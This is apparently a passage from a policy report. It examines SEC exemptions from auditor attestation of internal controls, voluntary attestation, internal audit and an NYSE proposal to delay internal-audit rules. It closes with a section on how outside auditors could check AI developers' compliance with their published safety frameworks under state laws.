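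Abnormal accruals are a useful third measure because they don't depend on anyone discovering or admitting an error, but they are imprecise, particularly at a drug developer with no sales. Because all three measures agree, a large decline in the reliability of these companies' accounts looks unlikely, though a modest one could have gone undetected.

### Evidence that attestation is worth paying for

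SEC staff viewed attestation more favourably in their 2011 study. They concluded that auditors' tests had generally found deficiencies that management had not disclosed, and that attestation appeared to improve financial reporting. Their evidence came from accelerated filers, most of which were larger than companies with a public float near $75 million and had more revenue than those exempted in 2020.

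Investors also seem to value the auditor's opinion. According to the SEC, Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) looked at companies that had reported control deficiencies and later received a clean attestation. The return investors demanded for holding the shares fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time of the clean opinion. For a company worth $1 billion, that is about $15 million a year, many times the cost of an attestation.

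Not all of this gain can be credited to the attestation, because the companies had also fixed their controls. An exempt company can do the same, although its investors would have only management's word for it. Most companies have no material weakness to fix in a given year, so they can't expect such a gain.

Chaplinsky and colleagues found that newly public companies eligible for the 2012 exemption sold their first shares at a larger discount than similar companies had before it. A company raising $200 million would lose $2 million if the discount were one percentage point larger, which is more than nine years of savings at $210,000 a year. But the 2012 law also let these companies disclose less about other matters, and the researchers couldn't determine how much of the discount was due to the missing attestation. Most eligible companies still chose the lighter rules.

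Company insiders have sometimes viewed attestation more favorably than their lobbying would suggest. Alexander and colleagues (2013) surveyed them in 2008 and 2009, and respondents thought the benefits outweighed the costs, especially once they had some experience with it. However, fewer people answered that question than the others, and those who did may have been the more satisfied ones. GAO describes a later survey of 14 biotechnology executives, who thought attestation improved controls but helped less with detecting fraud or raising capital.

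### The SEC's estimate for 2026

The SEC estimates that its May 2026 proposal would save companies about $1.87 billion a year. That figure covers all the relief in the proposal, including lighter disclosure of executive pay. For attestation alone, the SEC assumes each newly exempt company would save $202,500 in outside fees and 375 hours of staff time. At the SEC's rate of $616 an hour, that time is worth $231,000, bringing the saving to $433,500 per company. For the 1,596 companies that would become exempt, the total is about $692 million a year.

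The SEC seems to have counted more than this. It applies the saving to all 1,892 annual reports that it expects the proposal to affect, which gives about $820 million. The 1,596 companies also include banks that would still need an attestation under separate federal banking rules. The SEC calculated the $202,500 by adding 50% for inflation to its 2020 estimate of $135,000, but GAO found no significant change in its sample's audit fees between 2019 and 2023. However, the newly exempt companies would be larger than those in earlier studies and would probably pay more for their attestations, so the actual saving per company could be higher.

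The SEC weighs the $1.87 billion against annual costs of $73,920 for a small new disclosure about unresolved comments from SEC staff. It discusses the possible harm to investors at length but lacks the data to put a dollar value on it. The $1.87 billion is therefore an estimate of what companies would save on compliance, and any losses to investors would have to be subtracted from it.

By a rough calculation, the exemption would save more than it cost if each undisclosed weakness cost investors less than about $12 million a year on average. This assumes that the exemption led 3.5% of the newly exempt companies, or 56, to leave a material weakness undisclosed, the share that Ge and colleagues estimated for small companies. Dividing the $692 million annual saving by 56 gives about $12 million, which is 1.2% of the value of a company worth $1 billion. Many weaknesses would do far less damage,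 but one serious fraud could cost hundreds of millions, and nobody has measured the average for companies of this size.

The SEC accepts research linking ineffective ICFR to more restatements, more fraud and a higher cost of capital. It presents McCallen and colleagues' study of the 2020 exemption as a contrasting view. It argues that the newly exempt companies would lose less from exemption than smaller ones, because they are more established and have more analysts and large institutions watching them. It adds that their controls would have passed a recent attestation, so any decline should be gradual.

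These are fair arguments, but the SEC concedes in a footnote that larger companies may have good controls partly because auditors have been testing them. If so, their present record is a poor guide to what would happen without the tests. A gradual decline would also be harder to detect, and studies of the first few years might wrongly find the exemption harmless. The SEC adds that reliable accounts may matter more at larger companies. Hutton and Swanquist make the same point in a 2025 working paper on size limits.

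### Companies near $2 billion

The research that commenters sent the SEC linked earlier exemptions for low-revenue companies to more share sales and no detectable harm to their reporting, according to Mondaq. Some of those extra sales may have come from companies that had been holding back to keep their float below $75 million, since the 2020 rule let companies with little revenue grow well past that limit. That would be a real benefit, but a company with a float of $1.5 billion is already far above every existing limit, so it has no reason to hold back sales to stay under one.

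The researchers had good reason to warn against extending their findings. A drug developer with no sales can't misstate its revenue and may run its whole business from one building. A manufacturer with a $1.5 billion float might have factories in six countries, thousands of customers and several accounting systems left over from acquisitions. Its auditor has far more controls to test, and more of them could fail without the chief financial officer ever noticing.

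Studies of companies with a public float near $75 million have a different limitation, which is that a few hundred thousand dollars is a serious expense for these businesses. On the SEC's figures, an attestation costs 0.54% of public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) for a company with a float of $80 million, but only 0.02% at $1.9 billion. The finding that small companies gain little for their money may be correct but still be weak evidence about companies that pay so much less in proportion.

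Emerging growth companies come closest in size, since they can have public floats of up to $700 million without an attestation. They restate their accounts more often than other companies, but they are also young, while many of the companies near $2 billion have been public for decades.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from these differences. Attestation could have been a poor bargain for a company worth $22 million in 2005 and made little difference to a drug developer in 2021, yet still be worth its cost at a large manufacturer. The studies also measure different things. Iliev's result on share returns concerns whether shareholders gained from attestation after paying for it. McCallen and colleagues tested only whether quality declined, and attestation could have been useful in some companies even if they found no decline.

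No established company with substantial revenue and a public float near $2 billion has had an exemption, so there is no direct evidence of how exemption would affect such companies. The SEC could obtain some by exempting companies in stages. It considered a limit of $1 billion, under which 334 more companies would keep their attestations, at a cost it estimated at about $145 million a year. Researchers could then compare companies on either side of $1 billion before the SEC decided whether to raise the limit. They would still need an outsider to test the controls at a sample of companies in both groups.

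## Exempt companies that choose to be attested

An exempt company may still pay its auditor for an attestation, and a few do. Their managers take on an expense the law doesn't require and risk an adverse opinion. Brown, Pacharn and colleagues (2012), in *The Valuation Effect and Motivations of Voluntary Compliance with Auditor's Attestation*, explain the choice as a signal. A company with good controls pays for an attestation because investors can't see for themselves that the controls are good. Investors believe the signal because a company with weak controls would probably lose by doing the same.

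### When a sound company would pay

Suppose 100 exempt companies each owe a bank $30 million. Half have sound controls and half have a material weakness. The managers know which kind they run, but all 100 companies report effective ICFR. The bank would charge 7% if it knew a company's controls were sound and 9% if it knew they were weak. Since it can't tell, it charges all 100 companies 8%.

An attestation costs $219,000 a year, the median fee increase that GAO found when companies lost their exemption. A sound company with a clean opinion would pay 7% and save $300,000 in interest, a net gain of $81,000. If all the sound companies get attested, the bank concludes that the rest are weak and charges them 9%. The table shows each company's choice at that point, assuming that an auditor would find the weakness at 80% of weak companies.

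| Per year | Sound company | Weak company |
|---|---|---|
| Interest without an attestation | $2,700,000 | $2,700,000 |
| Average interest with one | $2,100,000 | $2,580,000 |
| Interest saved | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of the attestation | $219,000 | $219,000 |
| Result | Gains $381,000 | Loses $99,000 |

Both companies pay the same fee, but the weak one will probably get an adverse opinion. The signal's value therefore depends on how often auditors find weaknesses. If they found only a third of them, a weak company could expect to save $400,000 in interest and would buy an attestation too. The bank would then learn much less from a clean opinion. A rate that low is plausible, since only 34% of the restating companies in Radu and Segalin Zanella's study had received an adverse opinion beforehand.

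The example also assumes that managers know whether their controls work. The freezer maker's managers sincerely believe that theirs do, so they might pay for an attestation expecting a clean opinion and get an adverse one. Investors would learn about the controls from the auditor's tests, but not from the managers' willingness to have them tested.

In the example, the weak companies pay as much in extra interest as the sound ones save. The bank collects $240 million in interest either way, and the 50 sound companies also pay auditors about $11 million. Attestation makes the group as a whole better off only if it has some further benefit, such as leading weak companies to repair their controls to avoid the 9% rate.

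### How many companies choose it

In its 2013 report, GAO counted the companies that obtained an attestation even though their small size exempted them. It also counted how many exempt companies restated their accounts each year.

| Year | Exempt companies with an attestation | Share of exempt companies | Restated, with an attestation | Restated, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 80 | 1.3% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
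| 2006 | 103 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2007 | 160 | 2.9% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| 2008 | 256 | 4.3% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| 2009 | 435 | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| 2010 | 350 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| 2011 | 299 | 5.5% | 7.7% | 7.6% |

Some of these companies were probably not signalling anything, since GAO thinks some complied early because they expected the postponed requirement to take effect. After the exemption became permanent in 2010, the number of exempt companies obtaining attestation fell to 299, almost a third below its peak. Those 299 more likely chose attestation deliberately, although some may just not have stopped yet.

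The companies that the SEC exempted in 2020 had already paid the start-up costs of attestation, so continuing it would have cost them less than starting for the first time. McCallen and colleagues found that these companies still rarely obtained an attestation voluntarily.

### The box on the cover

Voluntary attestation works as a signal only if investors notice it. While the exemption was temporary, the SEC made exempt companies state in their annual reports that they did not have to obtain an attestation. It dropped this requirement in 2010. To work out whether a company had obtained an attestation, investors then had to rely on its filer status or look for an opinion on ICFR in the auditor's report.

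GAO recommended in 2013 that the SEC consider requiring companies to say plainly whether they had an attestation. The SEC replied that investors could easily find out from the annual report. Its officials also said that it seldom makes companies disclose whether they comply with rules that don't apply to them, partly because this could influence what the companies do. But if attestation is a signal, that influence is a large part of the reason to require disclosure, because a sound company has less reason to pay for an attestation its investors will overlook. In GAO's survey of companies that had obtained attestations, an estimated 57% favoured the disclosure.

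The SEC reversed its position in 2020, when it widened the exemption and added a box to the covers of Forms 10-K, 20-F and 40-F for companies to indicate whether the filing includes an auditor attestation. No commenter had opposed the box. Companies must also tag the answer in a machine-readable format, so investors can sort thousands of companies by it without opening their reports. The box doesn't show whether the auditor's opinion was clean or adverse, so readers still have to check the report for that.

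Even investors who notice may not care. A chart in the SEC's 2020 rule appeared to show share prices rising when low-revenue companies disclosed ineffective ICFR. Commissioner Allison Herren Lee, in the SEC's *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements*, called this counterintuitive and said it deserved deeper scrutiny. The SEC argued that the value of such companies depends more on their prospects than on their current accounts. For example, someone who buys shares in a drug developer mostly cares whether the drug will succeed, and a clean opinion on the company's controls doesn't make that more likely.

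### How lenders and investors respond

Weak controls seem to raise a company's financing costs. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk* (2009), by Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues, found that companies with control deficiencies had riskier shares and a higher cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand. GAO cites other studies in which lenders charged more, set stricter terms or were less willing to lend after an adverse opinion.

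The most direct evidence on voluntary attestation comes from a 2013 working paper by Cassell, Myers and Zhou, which GAO summarises. They found that exempt companies with an attestation had significantly lower costs of both debt and equity than exempt companies without one. GAO does not say how much lower.

Brown, Elayan and colleagues (2016), in *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers from compliance*, looked at small companies' share prices on November 4, 2009, when news came that these companies would be permanently exempt. The shares fell, whereas they should have risen if investors had thought attestation a waste of money. Most of the loss was at companies that had not voluntarily obtained an attestation and that the requirement would have forced to get one.

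This is hard to reconcile with Zhang's finding that the smallest companies gained value when the SEC gave them longer extensions. In the meantime, the median cost of attestation had fallen from about $358,000 to $275,000 after the 2007 reforms, according to SEC figures that GAO cites, which may have made attestation seem more worthwhile. But the 2009 result depends on a single announcement, and other news that day could have hurt the companies without attestations more than the rest.

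The result is less favourable for newly public companies. They don't have to comply with Section 404 when they first sell shares, but some do. *IPO Firms' Voluntary Compliance with SOX 404* tested whether this reduced underpricing, the amount by which shares are sold too cheaply in the offering. Underpricing is usually measured by how much the price rises on the first day of trading. Neither full compliance nor a discussion of controls by management reduced it, and the companies' later performance was no better. Buyers in an initial offering may already rely on the banks selling the shares, or may care much more about growth than about controls.

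Larger companies face a similar choice when they buy another business, which they may leave out of the controls audit for a year. Carnes, Christensen and Lamoreaux (2019) found that shares of companies that did so fell on the day they disclosed it in their annual reports. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports a one-day drop of up to 0.44% relative to companies that included the new business, or $4.4 million for a company worth $1 billion. But a buyer may leave a business out because its financial records are poor, and investors who suspect this may be reacting to it more than to the missing tests.

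Credit rating agency staff gave different answers when GAO interviewed them about voluntary attestation for its 2025 report. Two said it would give them more confidence in a company's financial reporting. Another said it might not affect the rating, which depends on each company's circumstances. Both can be true, since an analyst can trust the accounts more and still conclude from them that the company has too much debt. If the rating doesn't change, though, the extra confidence may not lower the company's borrowing costs.

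### Sound companies select themselves

Exempt companies with an attestation restated less often than those without one in every year from 2005 to 2010, and slightly more often in 2011. GAO's averages for the whole period are 7.5% with an attestation and 8.9% without. The gap amounts to only about 24 restatements. Companies with an attestation had 111, and would have had about 135 if they had restated at the other group's rate each year.

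Attestation may not have caused even this difference. Suppose it has no effect, and that 5% of sound companies and 11% of weak ones restate each year. If 75% of the companies that choose attestation are sound, 6.5% of that group will restate. If only 35% of the other companies are sound, 8.9% of that group will restate. Attestation would appear to prevent restatements only because more of the companies that chose it were already sound.

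The companies do differ in other ways. Brown and colleagues found that those with a voluntary attestation were more likely to use one of the four largest audit firms, had more analysts following them and performed better as businesses. They probably also had more revenue. In 2011 their audits cost an average of 1.2% of revenue, compared with 3.4% for other exempt companies, and adding an attestation can't have made an audit that much cheaper.

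Restatements can also make attestation look worse than it is. GAO counted each restatement in the year the company announced it, regardless of which year's accounts were wrong. If the freezer maker obtained its first attestation in 2009 and the auditor's tests exposed an error in its 2007 sales, GAO would count the restatement among those of companies with an attestation.

Companies that voluntarily publish a favourable control report may be advertising good performance rather than effective controls. That was the conclusion of *The role of voluntary internal control reporting in earnings quality*, which examined Chinese listed companies that first published such a report voluntarily in 2007. Their reported earnings were of higher quality than other companies' in 2007 but not in 2006.

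Self-selection matters less to an investor than to a regulator. An investor choosing between two companies can use the attestation box on the annual report's cover even if attestation changes nothing, provided that sound companies are more likely to tick it. A regulator deciding whether to require attestation for every company needs to know how it would affect those that don't want it, and evidence from companies that volunteer can't show that. Anyone judging AI developers in general by those that invite outside reviewers would face the same difficulty.

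### Why so few companies pay for it

McCallen and colleagues take the low uptake after 2020 as a sign that companies don't think attestation is worth its cost. Managers expressed a similar view in GAO's 2013 survey, where 63% of the exempt companies that had voluntarily obtained an attestation thought the costs outweighed the benefits, and 19% thought the opposite. The survey included any company that had done so since 2004, so some had probably paid for attestation to prepare for a requirement that never took effect. Only about a quarter of the companies surveyed replied.

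The likely savings on borrowing support the managers' view. The gap of two percentage points in the example of the 100 companies was generous. Kim, Song and Zhang (2011) found that companies with control weaknesses paid about 0.28 percentage points more on their loans. At that rate, a sound company with a $30 million loan would save at most $84,000 a year by proving that its controls were sound. To cover a fee of $219,000, it would have to borrow about $78 million, which is more than many exempt companies are worth.

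The other possibility is that attestation is worth its price, but the people who decide whether to buy it don't receive most of the benefit. GAO observed that companies generally judge attestation by its benefits to them, not to the market. In its survey, an estimated 52% of companies said attestation gave them more confidence in the accounts of other companies that had it, but only 30% thought it made investors more confident in their own.

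In principle, the share price should encourage managers to choose an attestation that investors value, because investors will pay more for the shares and managers who own shares will gain. But a chief financial officer with few shares gains little from a higher price, and could lose her job if the auditor finds a material weakness. Shareholders could demand an attestation, but at small companies they are mostly individuals, each with too little at stake to organise a campaign.

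Low uptake can also sustain itself. Suppose attestation costs each of the 100 companies in the example $350,000, about the average that GAO estimated for 2012. A sound company would save only $300,000 in interest if no other company had an attestation, so it wouldn't get one, but it would save $600,000 if every other sound company had one, so it would. Either situation can last, so few companies may choose attestation even where all the sound ones would if the others did. Only about one exempt company in 20 obtains an attestation, so investors have little reason to suspect those that don't.

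Evidence from the companies exempted in 2020 can't show which explanation is right. These companies have little revenue, so their investors probably care less than most about controls, and McCallen and colleagues found no sign that their accounts became less reliable. The SEC's 2026 proposal would provide a better test because it would exempt much larger companies, for which the fee is a trivial expense. If those companies also dropped their attestations, the fee would be a poor explanation, and it would be worth checking whether the managers who dropped them owned fewer shares than those who didn't.

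## Internal audit between self-assessment and outside attestation

An exempt company that won't pay for an attestation can still have internal auditors test its controls. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who test controls that other people in the company run, and they report their findings to the board's audit committee. They are more independent than managers assessing their own work, but less so than an outside audit firm.

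### Where internal auditors stand

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main association, describes internal audit's position in its Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who run the business, including its controls. The second is specialists who advise and monitor them, such as compliance officers. Internal audit is the third line, and it examines the work of the other two. The outside auditor belongs to none of the lines.

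At the garden-centre chain, for example, each shop manager might count the till every night and compare the cash with the day's sales. Head office staff write the procedure and chase shops that don't send in their counts. An internal auditor makes unannounced visits to a dozen shops and counts the tills again.

Internal auditors test controls but are not responsible for running them. One practitioner in NeuGroup's *Talking Shop* felt "some ownership for not catching" a problem with financial controls that internal audit had tested, but added that management owned the control.

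The chain's head of internal audit has some independence. She doesn't run the tills, so she isn't judging her own work, and she can take her findings to the audit committee without asking the chief financial officer. But he may decide her pay, and she may hope to run one of his departments later. A contractor doing her job wouldn't be seeking a promotion but would want the company to renew the contract.

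Executives can also influence what she examines. If the chief financial officer suggests she spend a year on shop tills, the audit committee may agree, because its members meet only a few times a year and know the business less well. Her reports could then be honest and thorough but not cover how the chain values its unsold plants, where a large error is much more likely.

A company pays both its internal auditors and its outside auditor, so neither is free of financial pressure. But the outside auditor signs a public opinion, and the PCAOB can inspect the work behind it. Internal auditors don't publish their findings, and the PCAOB can't discipline them.

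### How their work enters both reports

Management may base its own assessment on internal audit's tests, but it must reach the conclusion itself. These tests help most with high-risk controls, for which the SEC expects evidence from someone objective.

Internal auditors took on Section 404 work from the start. *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Work* (Rittenberg and Miller, 2005) surveyed 171 heads and managers of internal audit in late 2004, when most of their companies had just finished evaluating their controls. Most of the heads expected a major role in testing and monitoring controls for Section 404. The survey also found that the evaluations had led companies to restore basic controls, such as separation of duties and regular reconciliations, that had eroded when they cut staff or merged operations.

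The outside auditor may use internal audit's tests too, within PCAOB limits. The auditor first judges the internal auditors' competence by their education, experience and working papers. To judge their objectivity, the auditor asks whom they report to and who decides whether they keep their jobs. The auditor then checks some of their work, often by repeating a few of the tests.

If the chain's internal auditors have recounted the tills at 40 shops, the outside auditor might repeat the count at five and rely on the rest. The value of the unsold plants depends on estimates and is therefore riskier, so the auditor would have to do most of that testing personally. The outside auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion.

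Sharing the work saves money, but it makes the two reports less independent than they look. Suppose the internal auditors give shops a day's notice, so that managers who usually skip the count do it properly that night. Management would conclude that the control works, and the outside auditor might agree after repeating the count in the same way. Investors would read two favourable reports based largely on one flawed test.

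### Skill without independence

Lin, Pizzini and colleagues (2011), in *The role of the internal audit function in the disclosure of material weaknesses*, studied 214 companies that reported under Section 404. Companies disclosed fewer material weaknesses when their internal auditors had more education, used quality-assurance techniques in fieldwork, audited activities related to financial reporting, and checked that the company was fixing faults found earlier.

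The result on repairs probably reflects fewer weaknesses and not just less reporting, because a team that checks in September whether staff fixed a fault from April should leave fewer faults at year-end. The result on education is harder to interpret. Better-educated auditors may prevent weaknesses, but well-run companies that would have had good controls anyway may also be more likely to hire them.

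Skilled auditors are of limited use if they are afraid to report what they find. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*. They started from a theory that outside auditors are of little value unless they are both able to detect a misstatement and willing to insist on proper accounting.

The invented figures below show the share of a company's control weaknesses that internal auditors bring to the audit committee. Each figure is the share of weaknesses they find multiplied by the share of those they report.

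| | Report 25% of what they find | Report 90% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| Find 40% of weaknesses | 10% | 36% |
| Find 80% of weaknesses | 20% | 72% |

Doubling the auditors' ability to find weaknesses adds 10 percentage points if they lack independence and 36 if they have it. A study that ignored independence would average the two effects and might find that ability helps little. Abbott and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier research, which added points for competence and independence together in a single score, produced mixed results.

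They surveyed 189 chief internal auditors at Fortune 1000 companies about fiscal 2009. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the internal audit staff, and independence by comparing the audit committee's influence over internal audit with management's. They also considered whether the company used internal audit to train future managers, who might not want to offend people they could soon work for, and whether it relied heavily on contractors, which could make its own internal auditors fear for their jobs.

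As the theory predicted, internal audit improved financial reporting, judged by measures such as abnormal accruals, only where the auditors were both competent and independent. Hourly cost is a crude measure of competence, since an auditor in Manhattan costs more than an equally good one in Omaha. The companies also weren't assigned their internal auditors at random, so good management could explain part of the result.

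An investor can learn little about internal audit's independence from a company's formal reporting lines. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 96% of chief internal auditors agreed that internal audit reported to the audit committee. If nearly every company has this reporting line, an investor can't use it to identify the companies where executives in practice control internal audit's budget and its staff's careers.

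A Malaysian study, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, at first found that companies with better internal audit tended to have larger abnormal accruals, the opposite of what one would expect. The relationship reversed once the researchers excluded companies that outsourced internal audit or had political connections. This fits the view that internal auditors' circumstances affect how useful they are, but a result that depends on dropping part of the sample deserves some caution.

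### A substitute for attestation?

The freezer maker has no internal auditor, and its five-person finance team has nobody to spare. It could hire a contractor for perhaps 300 hours a year at $150 an hour. That would cost $45,000, about a fifth of the $219,000 median fee increase that GAO found for an attestation. The contractor could concentrate on the riskiest controls, because no rule would require it to gather enough evidence for an opinion on all of them.

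For that money, the contractor would probably discover that the supplier accountant can pay a new supplier without approval and that the warehouse system resets the freezers' ages. The contractor might even learn about the distributors' returns, because internal auditors can look at sales practices as well as accounts. If they visited the sales department in May, there would be months to create the missing control before year-end. An outside auditor who arrived in October would have less time and might never speak to a salesperson.

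Suppose the contractor thinks the early billing is a material weakness, but the chief financial officer insists it is a lesser deficiency. The contractor can take the disagreement to the audit committee. If the committee sides with the chief financial officer, the company reports effective ICFR and investors never hear about the dispute. An outside auditor who reached the contractor's conclusion in an attestation would have to publish an adverse opinion.

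Internal audit therefore helps more with weaknesses that nobody would otherwise find than with weaknesses that management plays down or conceals. It makes concealment riskier because more people know about the fault and a written report exists, but those people all work for the company or sit on its board.

Early attestations also suggest that internal audit and outside attestation are not interchangeable. Internal auditors were heavily involved in Section 404 work at many companies in 2004 and 2005, so they had probably already tested some of the controls that the outside auditors in Bedard and Graham's study found deficient.

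Very little of this evidence comes from companies like the freezer maker. Only four of the 171 people in Rittenberg and Miller's survey worked at companies with sales below $200 million, and Abbott and colleagues studied only large companies. Most large companies also need an attestation, so Abbott and colleagues' study can show what good internal auditors add to an outside auditor's tests, but not how well internal auditors would do without those tests.

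### The New York Stock Exchange's proposal

Whether a listed company must have internal auditors depends on where it lists. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has required them for about two decades, though a company may hire any outside firm except its independent auditor to do the work. Nasdaq has no such rule. It proposed one in 2013 but shelved it after companies questioned the costs and benefits.

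A company that lists on the NYSE through an initial public offering currently has one year to set up an internal audit function. On July 31, 2026, the exchange asked the SEC to let it extend this to five years. According to *IPOs* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, newly listed companies had complained that the deadline came while they were adjusting to being public. These companies are often replacing their accounting systems and hiring staff, and the NYSE argued that more time would make their internal audit functions more effective.

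This argument has some merit, since testing a billing system in March is of little use if the company will replace it in June. But controls also fail unnoticed during system changes, as when the freezer maker changed its accounting software and lost its check on new suppliers. A company that can't build its own team within a year can also hire a contractor, which weakens the argument that it needs five years.

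The exchange's second argument was that other rules already protect investors. Mondaq reports that the exchange cited the independent audit committee, the executives' certifications and both parts of Section 404, and described its own requirement as a supplement to them. The exchange also argued that a longer delay should not cause concern because Nasdaq requires no internal audit at all. Richard Chambers, a former head of the IIA, wrote in Accounting Today that the rule probably puts the NYSE at a disadvantage in attracting new listings.

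More than 100 people and organisations sent comments to the SEC, most of them critical, according to CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline*. The number of letters is weak evidence of wider opinion, because many came from internal auditors, who have an interest in the requirement. One of the few supporters, a senior manager at an accounting firm, thought five years might be too long but one year was fast. Brad Schafer, an accounting professor, objected that the NYSE had not said how many companies found the deadline difficult or estimated what a delay would cost.

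Jeffrey Mahoney, general counsel of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, criticised the NYSE's reliance on Section 404. He wrote that if the exchange had properly considered the SEC's proposal to exempt more companies from attestation, including every newly public company for five years, it might not have found the remaining safeguards sufficient.

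The table shows how the two proposals would interact for two companies in their third year on the NYSE. The smaller is an emerging growth company, and the larger has $3 billion of revenue and a public float of $5 billion.

| Rules in force | Smaller new company | Larger new company |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules | Internal audit | Internal audit and attestation |
| NYSE proposal only | Neither | Attestation |
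| SEC proposal only | Internal audit | Internal audit |
| Both proposals | Neither | Neither |

The NYSE's argument is weak for the smaller company under current rules because an emerging growth company has no auditor attestation to rely on. It works for the larger company only as long as the SEC keeps the attestation requirement. If both proposals took effect, neither company would be required to have anyone independent of management test its controls as a whole until its sixth year.

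A form letter in the SEC's *Letter Type A* claims that investors in most new companies would have "absolutely no independent oversight" of controls. This is an exaggeration, because an outside firm would still audit the accounts and independent directors would still sit on the audit committee. However, neither would have to test most of the controls.

The SEC took comments on the NYSE's proposal until September 8. It then had until November 16 to approve the change, reject it or open proceedings to consider it further. The SEC's own rules for public companies are due in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). If the SEC considers each proposal separately, it could treat attestation as a reason to delay internal audit and then remove the attestation. A new company would then have only management's own report under Section 404, with no internal auditor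 required to test the controls behind it.

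## Who checks AI developers' compliance with their safety frameworks

In a published safety framework, an AI developer promises to test its models for specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. It sets thresholds for these capabilities and states what it will do if a model crosses one, which may include adding safeguards, guarding the model more closely against theft or delaying its release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published a framework by May 2025. Outsiders and many of a company's own employees and directors often can't tell whether it keeps these promises.

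Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons before releasing it. It also promises that if a model scores above a threshold, it will run a filter that blocks dangerous requests from all customers. A new model crosses the threshold, and the developer releases it with the filter on. Three months later, a sales manager lets a large drug company use the model without the filter, because the filter had been blocking the company's legitimate research. He doesn't think to tell the safety team. The developer has broken its framework, but the people who would vouch for its compliance don't know.

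### Testing a model and auditing a company

An outside evaluator might ask the new model 500 questions about pathogens, or spend a week trying to get a dangerous request past the filter. Both tests could be excellent and still miss the breach, because the filter works well wherever it is switched on.

A compliance audit examines whether the developer did what it promised. The auditor would compare the date of the safety tests with the release date, find out who read the results, and use the developer's own systems to list the accounts that lack the filter. The drug company would be on that list, so the auditor could find the breach without querying the model.

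Only a compliance audit corresponds to an auditor attestation. It is like testing whether the plumbing wholesaler's manager really approves payments, whereas testing the model is like counting the valves in the warehouse. A compliance audit can include some model testing, since an auditor might repeat a few of the developer's tests to see whether staff ran them properly.

A developer can comply perfectly with its safety framework without making anyone safer if it sets its threshold so high that no model will ever cross it. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. Weak criteria are less of a problem for financial auditors because regulators define a material weakness and management can't redefine it, whereas an AI developer largely writes the criteria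 for its own audit.

### Who can vouch for compliance

The table sorts the possible arrangements by who vouches for the developer's compliance, and shows what would probably happen in the example.

| Who vouches | What would probably happen | Counterpart in financial reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The safety team states in good faith that the filter is on for everyone | Management report at an exempt company |
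| An internal auditor | Someone outside the safety team checks the list of accounts and tells the board | Internal audit |
| An outsider who reviews the developer's report | The reviewer finds the report well argued but never sees the list | An auditor who only reads management's file |
| An outsider who tests compliance | The auditor obtains the list and reports the breach | Auditor attestation |
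| A regulator | An official reads a summary, and may investigate after a tip or an accident | SEC review and enforcement |

An outside review of the developer's report is different from a test of compliance, though the two are easy to confuse because both produce a document with an independent party's name on it. A reviewer can catch weak reasoning or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. But if the report omits the drug company because its writers didn't know about it, the reviewer can't notice the omission.

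### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on safety frameworks. All three let developers decide most of what they promise in their frameworks, and only Illinois requires an outsider to test whether developers keep those promises.

| Law | What a large developer reports | Who must test compliance | Largest fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Its framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of the risks from internal use | No outsider | $1 million |
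| New York, RAISE Act | Its framework and a report on each new model | No outsider | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Its framework and a report on each new model | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's law covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which lists ten subjects the framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the developer's approach to using outside assessors. The law doesn't require developers to hire any assessors.

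When a developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. But SB 53 doesn't require a yearly conclusion like the one management must state under Section 404(a). In the example, the developer's report on the new model would have been accurate when it was published, and the developer would not clearly have to correct it when the sales manager removed the filter.

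SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. That exception might protect the safety team's statement about the filter, although the law doesn't specify how much checking makes a statement reasonable. The developer could still owe a penalty, because breaking its own framework is a separate violation with no such exception. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Unlike Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires a chief executive's personal certification, SB 53 doesn't require any executive to personally certify compliance.

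While the bill was under debate, legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The maximum fine would be only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, but a lawsuit would also make the breach public.

Employees are the most likely source of a tip. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation if they are responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A salesperson who knew about the drug company's exemption would probably not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law might protect them.

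New York's RAISE Act is similar. Lawmakers amended it to match California's law more closely and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must publish a report with each new model and may not make false or misleading statements. The fines in the table come from *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, which covers the December 2025 signing and predates the amendments.

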